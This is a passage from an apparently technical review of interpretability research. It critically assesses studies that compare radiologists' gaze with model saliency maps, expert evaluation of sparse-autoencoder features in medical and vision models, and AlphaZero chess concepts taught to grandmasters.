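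Several experiments support the account. Radiologists were less accurate when they saw a film in six separate pieces than when they saw it whole. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* reports that experienced radiologists needed only a split second to get the gist of a chest X-ray, but did worse when it was upside down, even with extra time. Holistic processing played little part when they judged isolated nodules. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, a briefly shown X-ray with a nodule on one side drew radiologists' attention to that side, although the X-ray was irrelevant to their task. It did not affect people without medical training in this way.

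In the most direct test of the account, experts and novices saw a medical image for 250 milliseconds, then searched it through a small window that followed their gaze and hid everything more than 2.5° away. If the first glimpse guides the search, as the account claims, this preview should have helped more than a meaningless pattern, but it didn't improve accuracy in either group and sometimes accuracy was worse. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that experts keep processing the whole image throughout the search, and that the small window prevented this. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, and they concede that its definitions are somewhat vague. They propose measuring radiologists' visual span by varying the size of the window, as Reingold and colleagues did with chess players.

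### Signs of cancer away from the cancer

Radiologists call their first impression of an image its "gist". Evans and colleagues found that experts who had glimpsed an image could tell better than chance whether it contained an abnormality, but couldn't say where. This suggests that the gist comes at least partly from something other than spotting the abnormality.

Mammograms provide stronger evidence, because a researcher can show tissue that contains no visible lesion. Radiologists who saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast could distinguish her mammogram from those of healthy women. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists several kinds of mammogram, including earlier ones from women who later developed cancer. The radiologists detected a signal in these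 earlier mammograms, before there were overt signs of cancer. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, repeated the test, giving viewers either half a second or unlimited time to look. Radiologists again did better than chance and better than untrained people, but the signal was weak, and more time made no consistent difference.

The signal may come from the texture of the breast as a whole. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* supports this by predicting first impressions from computer measurements of texture across the whole image. These impressions also seem to add information to a careful reading. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports this from a study in which 19 radiologists assessed 60 difficult cases,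 19 of them with cancer.

Gaze maps can't show information that radiologists use without looking directly at it. Suppose a model's diagnosis depends partly on the texture of healthy tissue far from the tumour, while the radiologist looks mostly at the tumour. Comparing the model with the gaze map would count the model's use of that tissue as an error, although the radiologist may have used the same texture. For a feature that seems to track general abnormality, radiologists' ratings after a half-second glimpse would be a better check than their eye movements.

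### Looking at a gorilla without seeing it

Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules. Each scan is a stack of images showing successive slices of the body, and each radiologist searched five stacks of 100 to 500 slices each. In the last stack, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five slices. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't mention the gorilla. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

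Gorillas don't appear in real scans, and this one was dark, while the radiologists were looking for small bright spots. But radiologists can also miss medically important objects. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a later review, found five radiology papers on the effect, some of which tested it with objects such as a large breast mass.

A gaze map of the last stack would show that those 12 radiologists had looked at the gorilla. If a model trained to find nodules gave the gorilla no weight, it would match what the radiologists perceived but not where they looked. A long fixation is also ambiguous, since a radiologist may stay on a spot because it is cancerous, hard to interpret, or looks like cancer but isn't.

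### From fixations and diagnoses to two maps

To compare gaze with a model, researchers convert both into maps of the same image:

1. They replace each fixation with a blurred spot, giving longer fixations more weight, and add the spots together. The blur allows for errors in the eye-tracker and for the fact that people see clearly a little way around the point they look at.
2. They compute a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the model's diagnosis.
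3. They resize the maps to match, set any negative values to zero, and divide each map by its total so that its values add up to 1.
4. They calculate how similar the two maps are.

Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used saliency methods. The last image-processing layer of a convolutional network contains many small grids of activations, A₁, A₂ and so on, each responding to different patterns in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis would rise if the activations in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average over the grid as its weight α. The map is

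saliency = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Taking the maximum removes evidence against the diagnosis. The grids are also coarse, often 14 by 14 cells, so the map can't show fine detail no matter how precisely the network processes the image.

The first quantitative comparison of this kind on chest X-rays revealed a serious confound. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used 91 X-rays that five radiologists had each examined. The researchers compared various maps with the average gaze of four radiologists and used the fifth's gaze to estimate the best score one could expect. They also tested a plain outline of the chest area around the lungs, which contains no information about disease.

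| Map | Correlation with gaze | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lung area | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM on the model with the best corrected score | 0.343 | 0.029 |

The outline matched radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist did. Radiologists spend most of their time looking at the lungs and heart on any chest X-ray, so a model can get a high score just by highlighting the middle of the image. The correction subtracts a map's correlation with the average gaze across all X-rays, aligned to lung position. A positive score means the map resembles the gaze on this X-ray more than it resembles typical gaze.

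After the correction, Grad-CAM scored the same as the fifth radiologist, but both scored barely above the 0 or so that a random map would get. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is, which is too generous given such low scores. The correction can also produce a tie between very different maps. The radiologist's map correlated strongly with both colleagues' gaze and typical gaze, while Grad-CAM's correlated weakly with both, and the subtraction removed that difference.

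The model does less well on a second measure, the probability that a map assigns a higher value to a place radiologists looked at on a given X-ray than to a place they look at on a typical one. Chance is 0.5. The fifth radiologist scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM scored 0.529, so the model was only half as far above chance as the radiologist.

The fifth radiologist's margin was small, so two radiologists' gaze maps have little in common beyond what is common to all chest X-rays. On the 17 normal X-rays, the fifth radiologist's map even resembled colleagues' gaze slightly less than it resembled typical gaze. Gaze is therefore a more useful reference for abnormal X-rays.

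### Three types of network against one radiologist

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of network with a radiologist's gaze. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. ViT-Base is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Vision Mamba reads the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary.

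The researchers trained the networks on 976 chest X-rays to classify each as normal, pneumonia or congestive heart failure, and tested them on 107. One certified radiologist with more than five years' experience had examined all the X-rays while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers did not use the gaze data in training, so a match between the networks and the radiologist was not guaranteed.

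The researchers used three measures. In the formulas, P is the saliency map, Q is the gaze map, M is the average of the two, and the sums run over all the pixels:

- Overlap = 1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M). This is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no pixels in common.
- Chi-square similarity = 1 − Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q). This runs from −1 to 1 and penalises differences most where both maps have little weight.
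- Pearson correlation measures whether the places with more weight than average in one map also have more than average in the other.

The table gives the average results on the test X-rays. In the frozen transformer, the researchers kept almost all the weights from earlier training on everyday photographs and trained only the last stage.

| Network | Accuracy | Saliency method | Overlap | Chi-square similarity | Correlation |
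|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | Grad-CAM | 0.545 | 0.265 | 0.152 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | Score-CAM | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | Ablation-CAM | 0.638 | 0.514 | 0.214 |
| Vision transformer | 81.3% | ViTLRP | 0.482 | 0.085 | 0.162 |
| Frozen transformer | 73.8% | ViTLRP | 0.653 | 0.558 | −0.043 |
| Vision Mamba | 63.6% | MambaLRP | 0.821 | 0.874 | −0.011 |

Vision Mamba had the highest overlap with the radiologist's gaze but was the worst at diagnosis, while the ordinary transformer had the lowest overlap and was the best. Freezing the transformer raised its overlap and lowered its accuracy. These are too few networks to prove that accuracy and overlap conflict, but among them, higher overlap with gaze did not mean better diagnosis.

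The published overlap scores don't fit the published formula. For any two maps, the overlap should fall short of 1 by at most half as much as the chi-square similarity does, but for Mamba the overlap falls short by 0.179 and the chi-square similarity by only 0.126. All six rows fit if the researchers calculated the divergence with natural logarithms and took its square root before subtracting it from 1, as a widely used software library does by default. Taking the square root would change the scores, but not which of two maps overlaps more with the gaze on a given X-ray.

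### How can two maps overlap without correlating?

Stefani and colleagues attribute Mamba's results to differences in what the measures capture. Correlation depends only on whether the two maps rise and fall together, not on how much weight they share. They conclude that Mamba's map identifies the right places to look but doesn't indicate how strongly to look there.

An invented image with four equal regions shows why the first half of that conclusion is doubtful:

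| | Gaze | Saliency | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maps cover the whole image | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Both maps cover only the left half | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

In the first row, both maps spread their weight almost evenly, so they overlap nearly perfectly even though their small peaks are unrelated. In the second row, both maps put all their weight on the left half but distribute it differently within that half. Their correlation is still high because both give the right half no weight. If Mamba's map had highlighted the region that interested the radiologist, its correlation should have been well above zero.

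We would expect high overlap without correlation if both maps were spread over most of the X-ray. A blank map that gave every pixel the same weight would probably have overlapped with the gaze at least as well as Mamba's did. Stefani and colleagues don't report a score for a blank map or for an outline of the lungs, so their overlap scores have no baseline. They also describe Mamba's maps in their example X-rays as highly localised, which is hard to reconcile with such a high overlap. Mamba's scores may also be unstable, since its overlap was only 0.738 on the training X-rays, a much larger gap than for any other network.

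The frozen transformer shows a similar pattern. The overlap rose from 0.482 to 0.653, but the correlation fell from 0.162 to slightly below zero. Stefani and colleagues suggest from the higher overlap that freezing may produce more meaningful explanations of medical images, but the simpler explanation for both changes is that the saliency map became more diffuse.

The three ResNet-50 rows come from the same network, but its correlation with gaze was 0.152 with one saliency method and 0.352 with another. That difference is larger than the difference between ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM and the transformer. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the scores could therefore make the network look more or less like a radiologist.

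For comparison, on photographs of birds, Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.74 with the gaze of people with no special knowledge of birds. A bird stands out from its background, and both people and networks have to find it. An effusion or a faint patch of pneumonia stands out less, so a model and a radiologist have more room to differ on X-rays.

### Training a model to look like a radiologist

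Other researchers use gaze to teach a model where to look. In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a model called GazeX on more than 30,000 frames of eye-tracking data from five radiologists. GazeX reads chest X-rays and writes reports, and it learns to produce a sequence of places to inspect along with its findings.

The researchers then compared these places with radiologists' gaze. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GazeX scored 0.62 for horizontal position and 0.65 for vertical position. The radiologists' own scan paths had average correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 with one another. Lee and colleagues conclude that GazeX agrees with radiologists about as well as they agree among themselves. The figures can't establish this, even though they come from the same X-rays, because they use different statistics and because the GazeX scores compare the centres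 of gaze clusters while the radiologists' correlations compare whole paths.

Even a perfect match with radiologists' gaze wouldn't validate GazeX. Its training rewarded it for reproducing that gaze, so a match on new X-rays shows that the training worked. Similarly, a probe trained on a grandmaster's ratings would be expected to agree with the grandmaster. A match also doesn't show that GazeX uses the places it lists, because a model could learn to output a convincing scan path and reach its diagnosis some other way. Researchers could test this by covering the areas GazeX lists and checking whether its findings change more than when they cover other areas of the same size.

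CoGaze, described in *Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the circularity. During training, CoGaze calculates how closely each patch of an X-ray matches the words a radiologist spoke while reading it. Part of its training penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this pattern of matches and the radiologist's gaze map. Stefani and colleagues' overlap score is based on the same divergence, so using it to test how well CoGaze matches gaze would measure something CoGaze was directly trained to improve.

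Only 1,711 of CoGaze's roughly 240,000 training images (0.7%) had gaze data. Adding the gaze penalty to a basic version of the model still raised its F1 score from 0.507 to 0.522 for mentioning the right findings in reports. This improvement is better evidence than a match with radiologists' gaze, because the model could have copied their gaze without writing better reports. Liu and colleagues also show example maps that closely resemble radiologists' gaze, and take them as a sign that CoGaze has captured human visual attention. These maps add little evidence, for the same reason as with GazeX.

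The improvement in reports shows that gaze contains useful information about X-rays. The researchers could test whether this information is specific to individual X-rays by training a control model on shuffled gaze, pairing each X-ray with a radiologist's gaze on a different one. If the control improved as much, the model would only have learned that the lungs and heart deserve attention.

### Tumours that readers barely looked at

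In *GazeXPErT*, Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave a model the readers' gaze as an input. Six trainees and seven specialists read 346 whole-body scans of cancer patients, with one trainee and one specialist for each scan. The scans combined CT, which shows anatomy, with PET, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive form of sugar. Tumours usually take up a lot of it, but inflamed tissue and some healthy tissue do too, so readers have to judge whether each bright spot is a tumour.

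The researchers trained a standard network to outline the tumours, once with the scan alone and once with an added map of where the readers had looked. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Adding the gaze map raised the Dice coefficient from 0.601 to 0.682. The proportion of the network's detections that were real lesions rose from 51% to 67%, and the proportion of lesions it found rose from 77% to 86%.

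Readers spent less than 8% of their time looking at tumours. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search itself contains information, since readers spent the rest checking other parts of the body for clues. That may be true, but 8% is not necessarily a small share. If tumours filled 1% of the scan, readers who looked at them 8% of the time would have given them eight times the average attention for their size, and a network could easily use that difference.

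The 8% may also be an underestimate. When readers pressed a key to select a lesion, their last recorded gaze point was on the lesion in only 6% of cases. The gaze point was about 1.1° from the lesion's centre on average, and many lesions were small. Part of this distance was eye-tracker error, and part was readers looking near a lesion instead of directly at it. If the researchers counted only gaze that landed on a tumour, they missed much of the time readers spent examining one.

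Wu and colleagues also warn that the same kind of readers produced both the gaze and the correct answers, so the two may share human biases. The gaze also directly shaped the answers, because when a reader selected a lesion, the software proposed the bright spot nearest to the reader's gaze, and the reader accepted, resized or rejected it. The gaze map therefore partly records how the answers were made. A stricter test would remove the gaze from the moments around each selection, give the network one reader's remaining gaze, and score it against the other reader's lesions. Trainees and specialists agreed on only 67% of lesions, so switching readers would make a real difference.

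The experiment doesn't show that the network perceives tumours as readers do, because the network was given the readers' gaze when it outlined the tumours. But the dataset could help with validation because it also records readers' decisions. Wu and colleagues had readers select a lesion, decide whether to accept it, and say whether they were certain it was related to cancer. Those decisions separate what readers recognised from what they only looked at, which the gorilla experiment shows is necessary.

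### What a match or mismatch with gaze can show

If a saliency map is accurate and matches radiologists' gaze better than an outline of the lungs does, the model probably relies on parts of the image that radiologists inspect. Such a match helps rule out crude shortcuts, such as diagnosing pneumonia from a label printed in the corner of the film. It is weak evidence of which concept the model uses, because fluid, infection and collapsed tissue can all appear at the bottom of the same lung.

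A mismatch is even harder to interpret. The radiologist may have noticed something from the corner of the eye or responded to the texture of the whole image. Radiologists also spend time looking at healthy areas to rule out problems, while the usual saliency maps show only evidence for the model's diagnosis. Another radiologist might have looked elsewhere. The saliency map might also misrepresent the model. Stefani and colleagues chose simple, standard networks partly because, with an unusual design, it is hard to tell whether a puzzling map reflects the model or a failure of the saliency method.

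Researchers could learn more from gaze data by testing one concept at a time. In the recordings that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used, radiologists dictated their reports while the eye-tracker ran, so researchers can extract where they looked around the time they mentioned each finding. Lee and colleagues report that radiologists concentrated on the bases of the lungs for effusions, and on the top and outer edges for pneumothorax (air around a lung). A map of the "pleural effusion" feature, computed separately from the model's overall diagnosis, should therefore highlight the bases rather than the lungs as a whole. It should switch sides when the fluid does, and the feature should stay inactive when pneumonia affects the same area and there is no fluid.

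Hiding parts of the image would be even more convincing, as it was in the study of chess players' visual span. A researcher could replace a tumour on a mammogram with healthy tissue from a similar image, then have radiologists and the model rate how suspicious the mammogram looks. Suppose both still rated it more suspicious than a normal mammogram, and both ratings fell when the researcher replaced the surrounding tissue as well. That would be good evidence that the model uses something like the radiologists' gist, and comparing gaze with saliency maps could not provide such evidence.

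## Can experts recognise or learn features found without labels?

Gaze can suggest where a feature should be active, but not what it stands for. A more direct test is to show people a few examples of a feature and ask them to predict when it will be active. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit this test because nobody has built a human concept into them. If people predict correctly, the feature probably matches a distinction that they make too. If they can't, the feature may be meaningless, or it may stand for something they haven't learned.

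### Getting the right answer by elimination

The usual test used to be a forced choice in which participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that people can pass this test without understanding the unit. If the weak examples include corn and one of the new images shows corn, a participant can pick the other one.

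To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32.

Because the two baselines differ, the networks' raw scores aren't comparable. An earlier study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines leaves about 23 and 26 points, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 could gain 46. As a share of the possible gain, the results are almost equal, at 57–58% and 57%. The old scores therefore don't show that either network is easier to understand.

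### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong alternative to eliminate. They trained SAEs on the last layer of six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from images labelled by people. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images without category labels and underlie many applications. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone.

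For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to recognising what it showed. Participants saw an artificial image designed to activate a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it was active. In the first task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

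The pointing score depends on how active the feature is at the place a participant clicks. Let p be the share of the image with lower activity than that place, and m the share with lower activity than the image's average. Then

score = 0.5 × p / m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5, the score for clicking on a spot of average activity, as chance, but random clicks don't always average 0.5. Their expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of the image with below-average activity. For a feature concentrated in a small area, m is perhaps 80%, which gives an expected score of 0.35. The test is therefore slightly harsher on concentrated features.

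The researchers used CLIP to measure each description's plausibility, meaning how well it fitted the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. They used a language model to measure agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions were. Six other models gave broadly similar results to CLIP's, which reduces the concern that using CLIP to judge descriptions of its own features is circular.

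| Model | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored better than all four foundation models of similar size on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the same kind of examples and stopping when a name feels right, so their confidence may mislead them too.

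Two properties of a network predicted how understandable its features were, but how well it classified or segmented images did not. Features active in a small area were easier to understand, and across the six networks this property had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing scores. Features were also easier to understand in networks that matched people's coarse judgements of similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one set of these judgements, the correlation was 0.84 with pointing and 0.85 with plausibility. On a second set, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.60, which could be chance with only six networks.

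Matching people's fine judgements, such as how similar two butterflies are, made no clear difference, and neither did relying on the same parts of an image as people do. The second result is another reason not to treat a match with human gaze as evidence that a feature's name is correct.

The advantage of coarse alignment may come partly from the training labels. ViT-S and ViT-B learned to sort images into categories that people had chosen, so their features may be closer to everyday words. A better test would be to train copies of one network with and without labels and compare their features.

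Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that people can't easily understand. Their experiment can't establish this, because the participants were members of the public recruited online. An ornithologist might easily recognise a feature that responds to the wing markings of one bird species, even if these participants couldn't. Repeating the test with ornithologists and bird photographs would separate features that need expertise from features that even experts don't recognise. Fine alignment might also matter more in such a test.

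### Who checks the names of medical features?

Medical experts have taken part in only a few of these studies. In the clearest example, *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) studied systems that search medical literature for passages relevant to a question. They trained an SAE on the numbers that represent each text. A language model then gave features labels such as "bone" and "kidney stones", based on the passages and questions that activated them most.

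Five medical experts each read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with one passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the passage was to activate the feature. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct answers. The AUROC was 0.92, meaning a passage that activated its feature would be rated higher than one that didn't about 92% of the time. The average ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly.

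The researchers drew these 30 features from the 60 that scored highest on an automatic test, out of a dictionary of 3,072. The result therefore shows that experts can use the best labels, but it doesn't show how many of the labels are good. With only 30 passages, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Averaging five people's ratings also removes some individual mistakes. When a language model did a similar task on a wider range of features, the correlation was only 0.44, and it fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 on other collections of medical texts.

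One of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples shows how a label can be too narrow. The question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" activated a feature labelled "pandemic impact", although neither the question nor the best passage mentions a pandemic. The feature may respond to anything that affects people's lives, and the passages used to name it may have happened to be about COVID-19. Experts could expose such errors if they saw passages that distinguish the two explanations, such as one about the impact of arthritis.

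In another example, the labels helped explain a mistake. The question was how to monitor newborn babies taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients above the passage with the answer because the acne passage repeated words such as "laboratory". The feature labelled "infant health" favoured the right passage, but three other features outweighed it.

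Radiology studies have relied more heavily on language models. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examined MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o named MAIRA-2's features from text alone, because the researchers doubted it could interpret X-rays reliably. A language model then used each name to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions had an F1 score above 0.75 for only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%), and below 0.5 for 46%.

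Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as random performance, but a model that always answered "active" would score 0.67 when half the examples are active. A score of 0.75 is therefore less impressive than it seems. No radiologist checked the names. GPT-4o never saw the X-rays, and some of the unexplained features may respond to something visible in them.

They also tried a causal test, pushing MAIRA-2's activations along a feature's direction and using a language model to compare the reports. Pushing a feature named "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies" added a small effusion to a report that had previously ruled one out, which supports the name. But it also changed how the report described another finding. Pushing a feature about notifying doctors by telephone added a collapsed lung and an effusion. Across the features they tested, unrelated changes were more common than the intended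 ones.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used the vision-language model MedGemma to describe features of CT and MRI scans and then to judge the descriptions. Given five descriptions for each feature, MedGemma ranked the right one first for 83 of 100 features from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse, a model trained on medical images, compared with 20 of 100 expected by chance.

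The judge saw the same images that MedGemma had used to write the description, so the test doesn't show whether the name would work on new images. The wrong answers came from randomly chosen features, so the judge could reject many of them by noticing that they described a different part of the body. The 100 features were those that scored highest on a measure of consistency. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

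In a blinded study using *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting SAE features, two pathologists looked at sets of images that activated features of a model trained on tissue images. They judged 82% of the sets to show a single concept, including all 50 that the tool had classified that way. This is better evidence than a language model's opinion, but agreeing that images share something is easier than naming what they share. Asking the pathologists to use a feature's name to predict which new images activate it would test whether the name is accurate.

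Researchers can instead train the features to match experts' concepts. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) began with an SAE trained without labels on prostate biopsies, then trained it further to predict where panels of three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands, which indicate more aggressive cancer. This let them name 69 of the 2,048 features. As with models trained on gaze, a match with the outlines is expected after such training.

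The stronger evidence comes from other data and a causal test. Without further training, the features detected cribriform glands in biopsies from another hospital with an AUROC of 0.849. Setting the features for a cancer pattern to zero removed between 49% and 98% of the grading network's predictions of that pattern. For each pattern, this had a larger effect than zeroing any of 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the original set in size and activity.

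The names are still less precise than they look. The features for dead tissue inside glands and for solid groups of tumour cells largely overlap the features for cords of cells, because the pathologists' outlines of these structures often coincided. The test shows that the network uses the features to grade cancer, but not that it distinguishes the three structures as a pathologist would.

### Finding concepts to teach

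Someone who doesn't recognise a concept may still be able to learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that strong chess players lacked but could learn. Probes, which need labels, had previously found only concepts that players already knew.

The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in training. AlphaZero's search then gave them the line of play it preferred and several that it rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and looked for a direction **v** in the activations that minimises

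|v₁| + |v₂| + …, such that **v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻

Here **z**⁺ is the activation at a step of the preferred line, and **z**⁻ is the activation at the same step of a rejected line. The condition has to hold at every step and for every rejected line. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. Minimising the sum sets most of the weights to zero, which should keep irrelevant information out of the concept. The formula as written allows **v** = 0, so a working version also has to require a minimum difference between the lines.

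This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Schut and colleagues checked the method on familiar concepts, using labelled positions. On new positions, the condition held 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening a strategic concept in the activations could also improve AlphaZero's results on puzzles with that theme, which suggests the network uses the direction.

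Most directions found without labels were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" to imitate the final version's preferences on some of those positions, then tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on the concept helped more than training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

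The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. The novelty score was

novelty = error in rebuilding **v** from the human games − error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero's games

A concept passed the second filter only if its score was positive for every number of directions tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both.

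This novelty score is based on games and doesn't measure what players know, since both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster may fully understand an idea but rarely play it, because it is risky or the right position seldom arises. Asking grandmasters was therefore an essential part of the test.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

Four grandmasters took part, including Vladimir Kramnik. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

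| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a difference this large only a few times in a hundred. But the first grandmaster accounts for almost half of the gain. Without that player, the total rises from 13 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be luck.

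Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues don't describe a control group of grandmasters who studied other positions or none. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as to expect a quiet move when the obvious one wins back a pawn. This is a serious possibility because, in the experiment with the student network, lessons on one concept also improved the network's play in random positions, though by less.

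The players may also have learned more than their scores show. In the final puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies.

A better experiment would teach half the players concept A and the other half concept B, then test everyone on both. If each group improved more on the concept it was taught, general practice couldn't explain the difference. Reversing the order of the two puzzle sets for half the players would control for differences in difficulty between the sets. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, fairly describes the human study as "preliminary", small in scale and a proof of concept.

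One puzzle shows what the players were trying to learn. A grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero instead used the bishop to provoke a pawn move first, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

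Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed its move in a later one. In AlphaZero's network, the concept was negatively linked to Stockfish's king safety concept, and in one puzzle AlphaZero left its king in the centre. Schut and colleagues think players may find this concept hard because they prioritise getting the king to safety.

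These lessons were probably too short for the players to build new templates. A grandmaster is more likely to take a piece of advice from four examples, such as "consider provoking a weakness before you retreat". Testing the players again after months of practice could show whether they begin to see the idea without looking for it.

### Known to both, or only to the machine?

To compare human and machine knowledge, Schut and colleagues use M for the set of what the machine represents and H for the set of what people represent. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both represent. M − H is what only the machine represents, and H − M is what only people represent. Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol astonished the commentators and was an early example of something that seemed to belong to M − H.

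A study that looks for a human concept in a network can find only concepts that humans and the network share (M ∩ H). If expert recognition is the only test, every feature outside that overlap fails, including the ones experts could learn the most from. A feature that experts don't recognise may therefore be a discovery, especially if the network outperforms them.

A feature that experts don't recognise may also be an artefact. A pathologist might not recognise a feature that tracks the scanner, for example, but it would reveal nothing new about cancer. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on a model of prostate tissue and looked for features that revealed which scanning procedure had produced an image. Some of these features responded to the image's background. The study then removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features, starting with those that most strongly indicated one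 of the procedures. For tissue prepared or scanned in unfamiliar ways, this slightly improved predictions of whether cancer would return, raising the average AUROC from 0.609 to 0.622.

A teachability test wouldn't detect such an artefact, because a second network could learn to recognise the scanner too. The feature also has to prove useful by a measure that doesn't depend on the first network's output. In chess, a player who has learned the concept should get better results, or an independent engine should confirm that the recommended moves are good. Schut and colleagues measured players' agreement with AlphaZero, which is much stronger than any person but can still be wrong.

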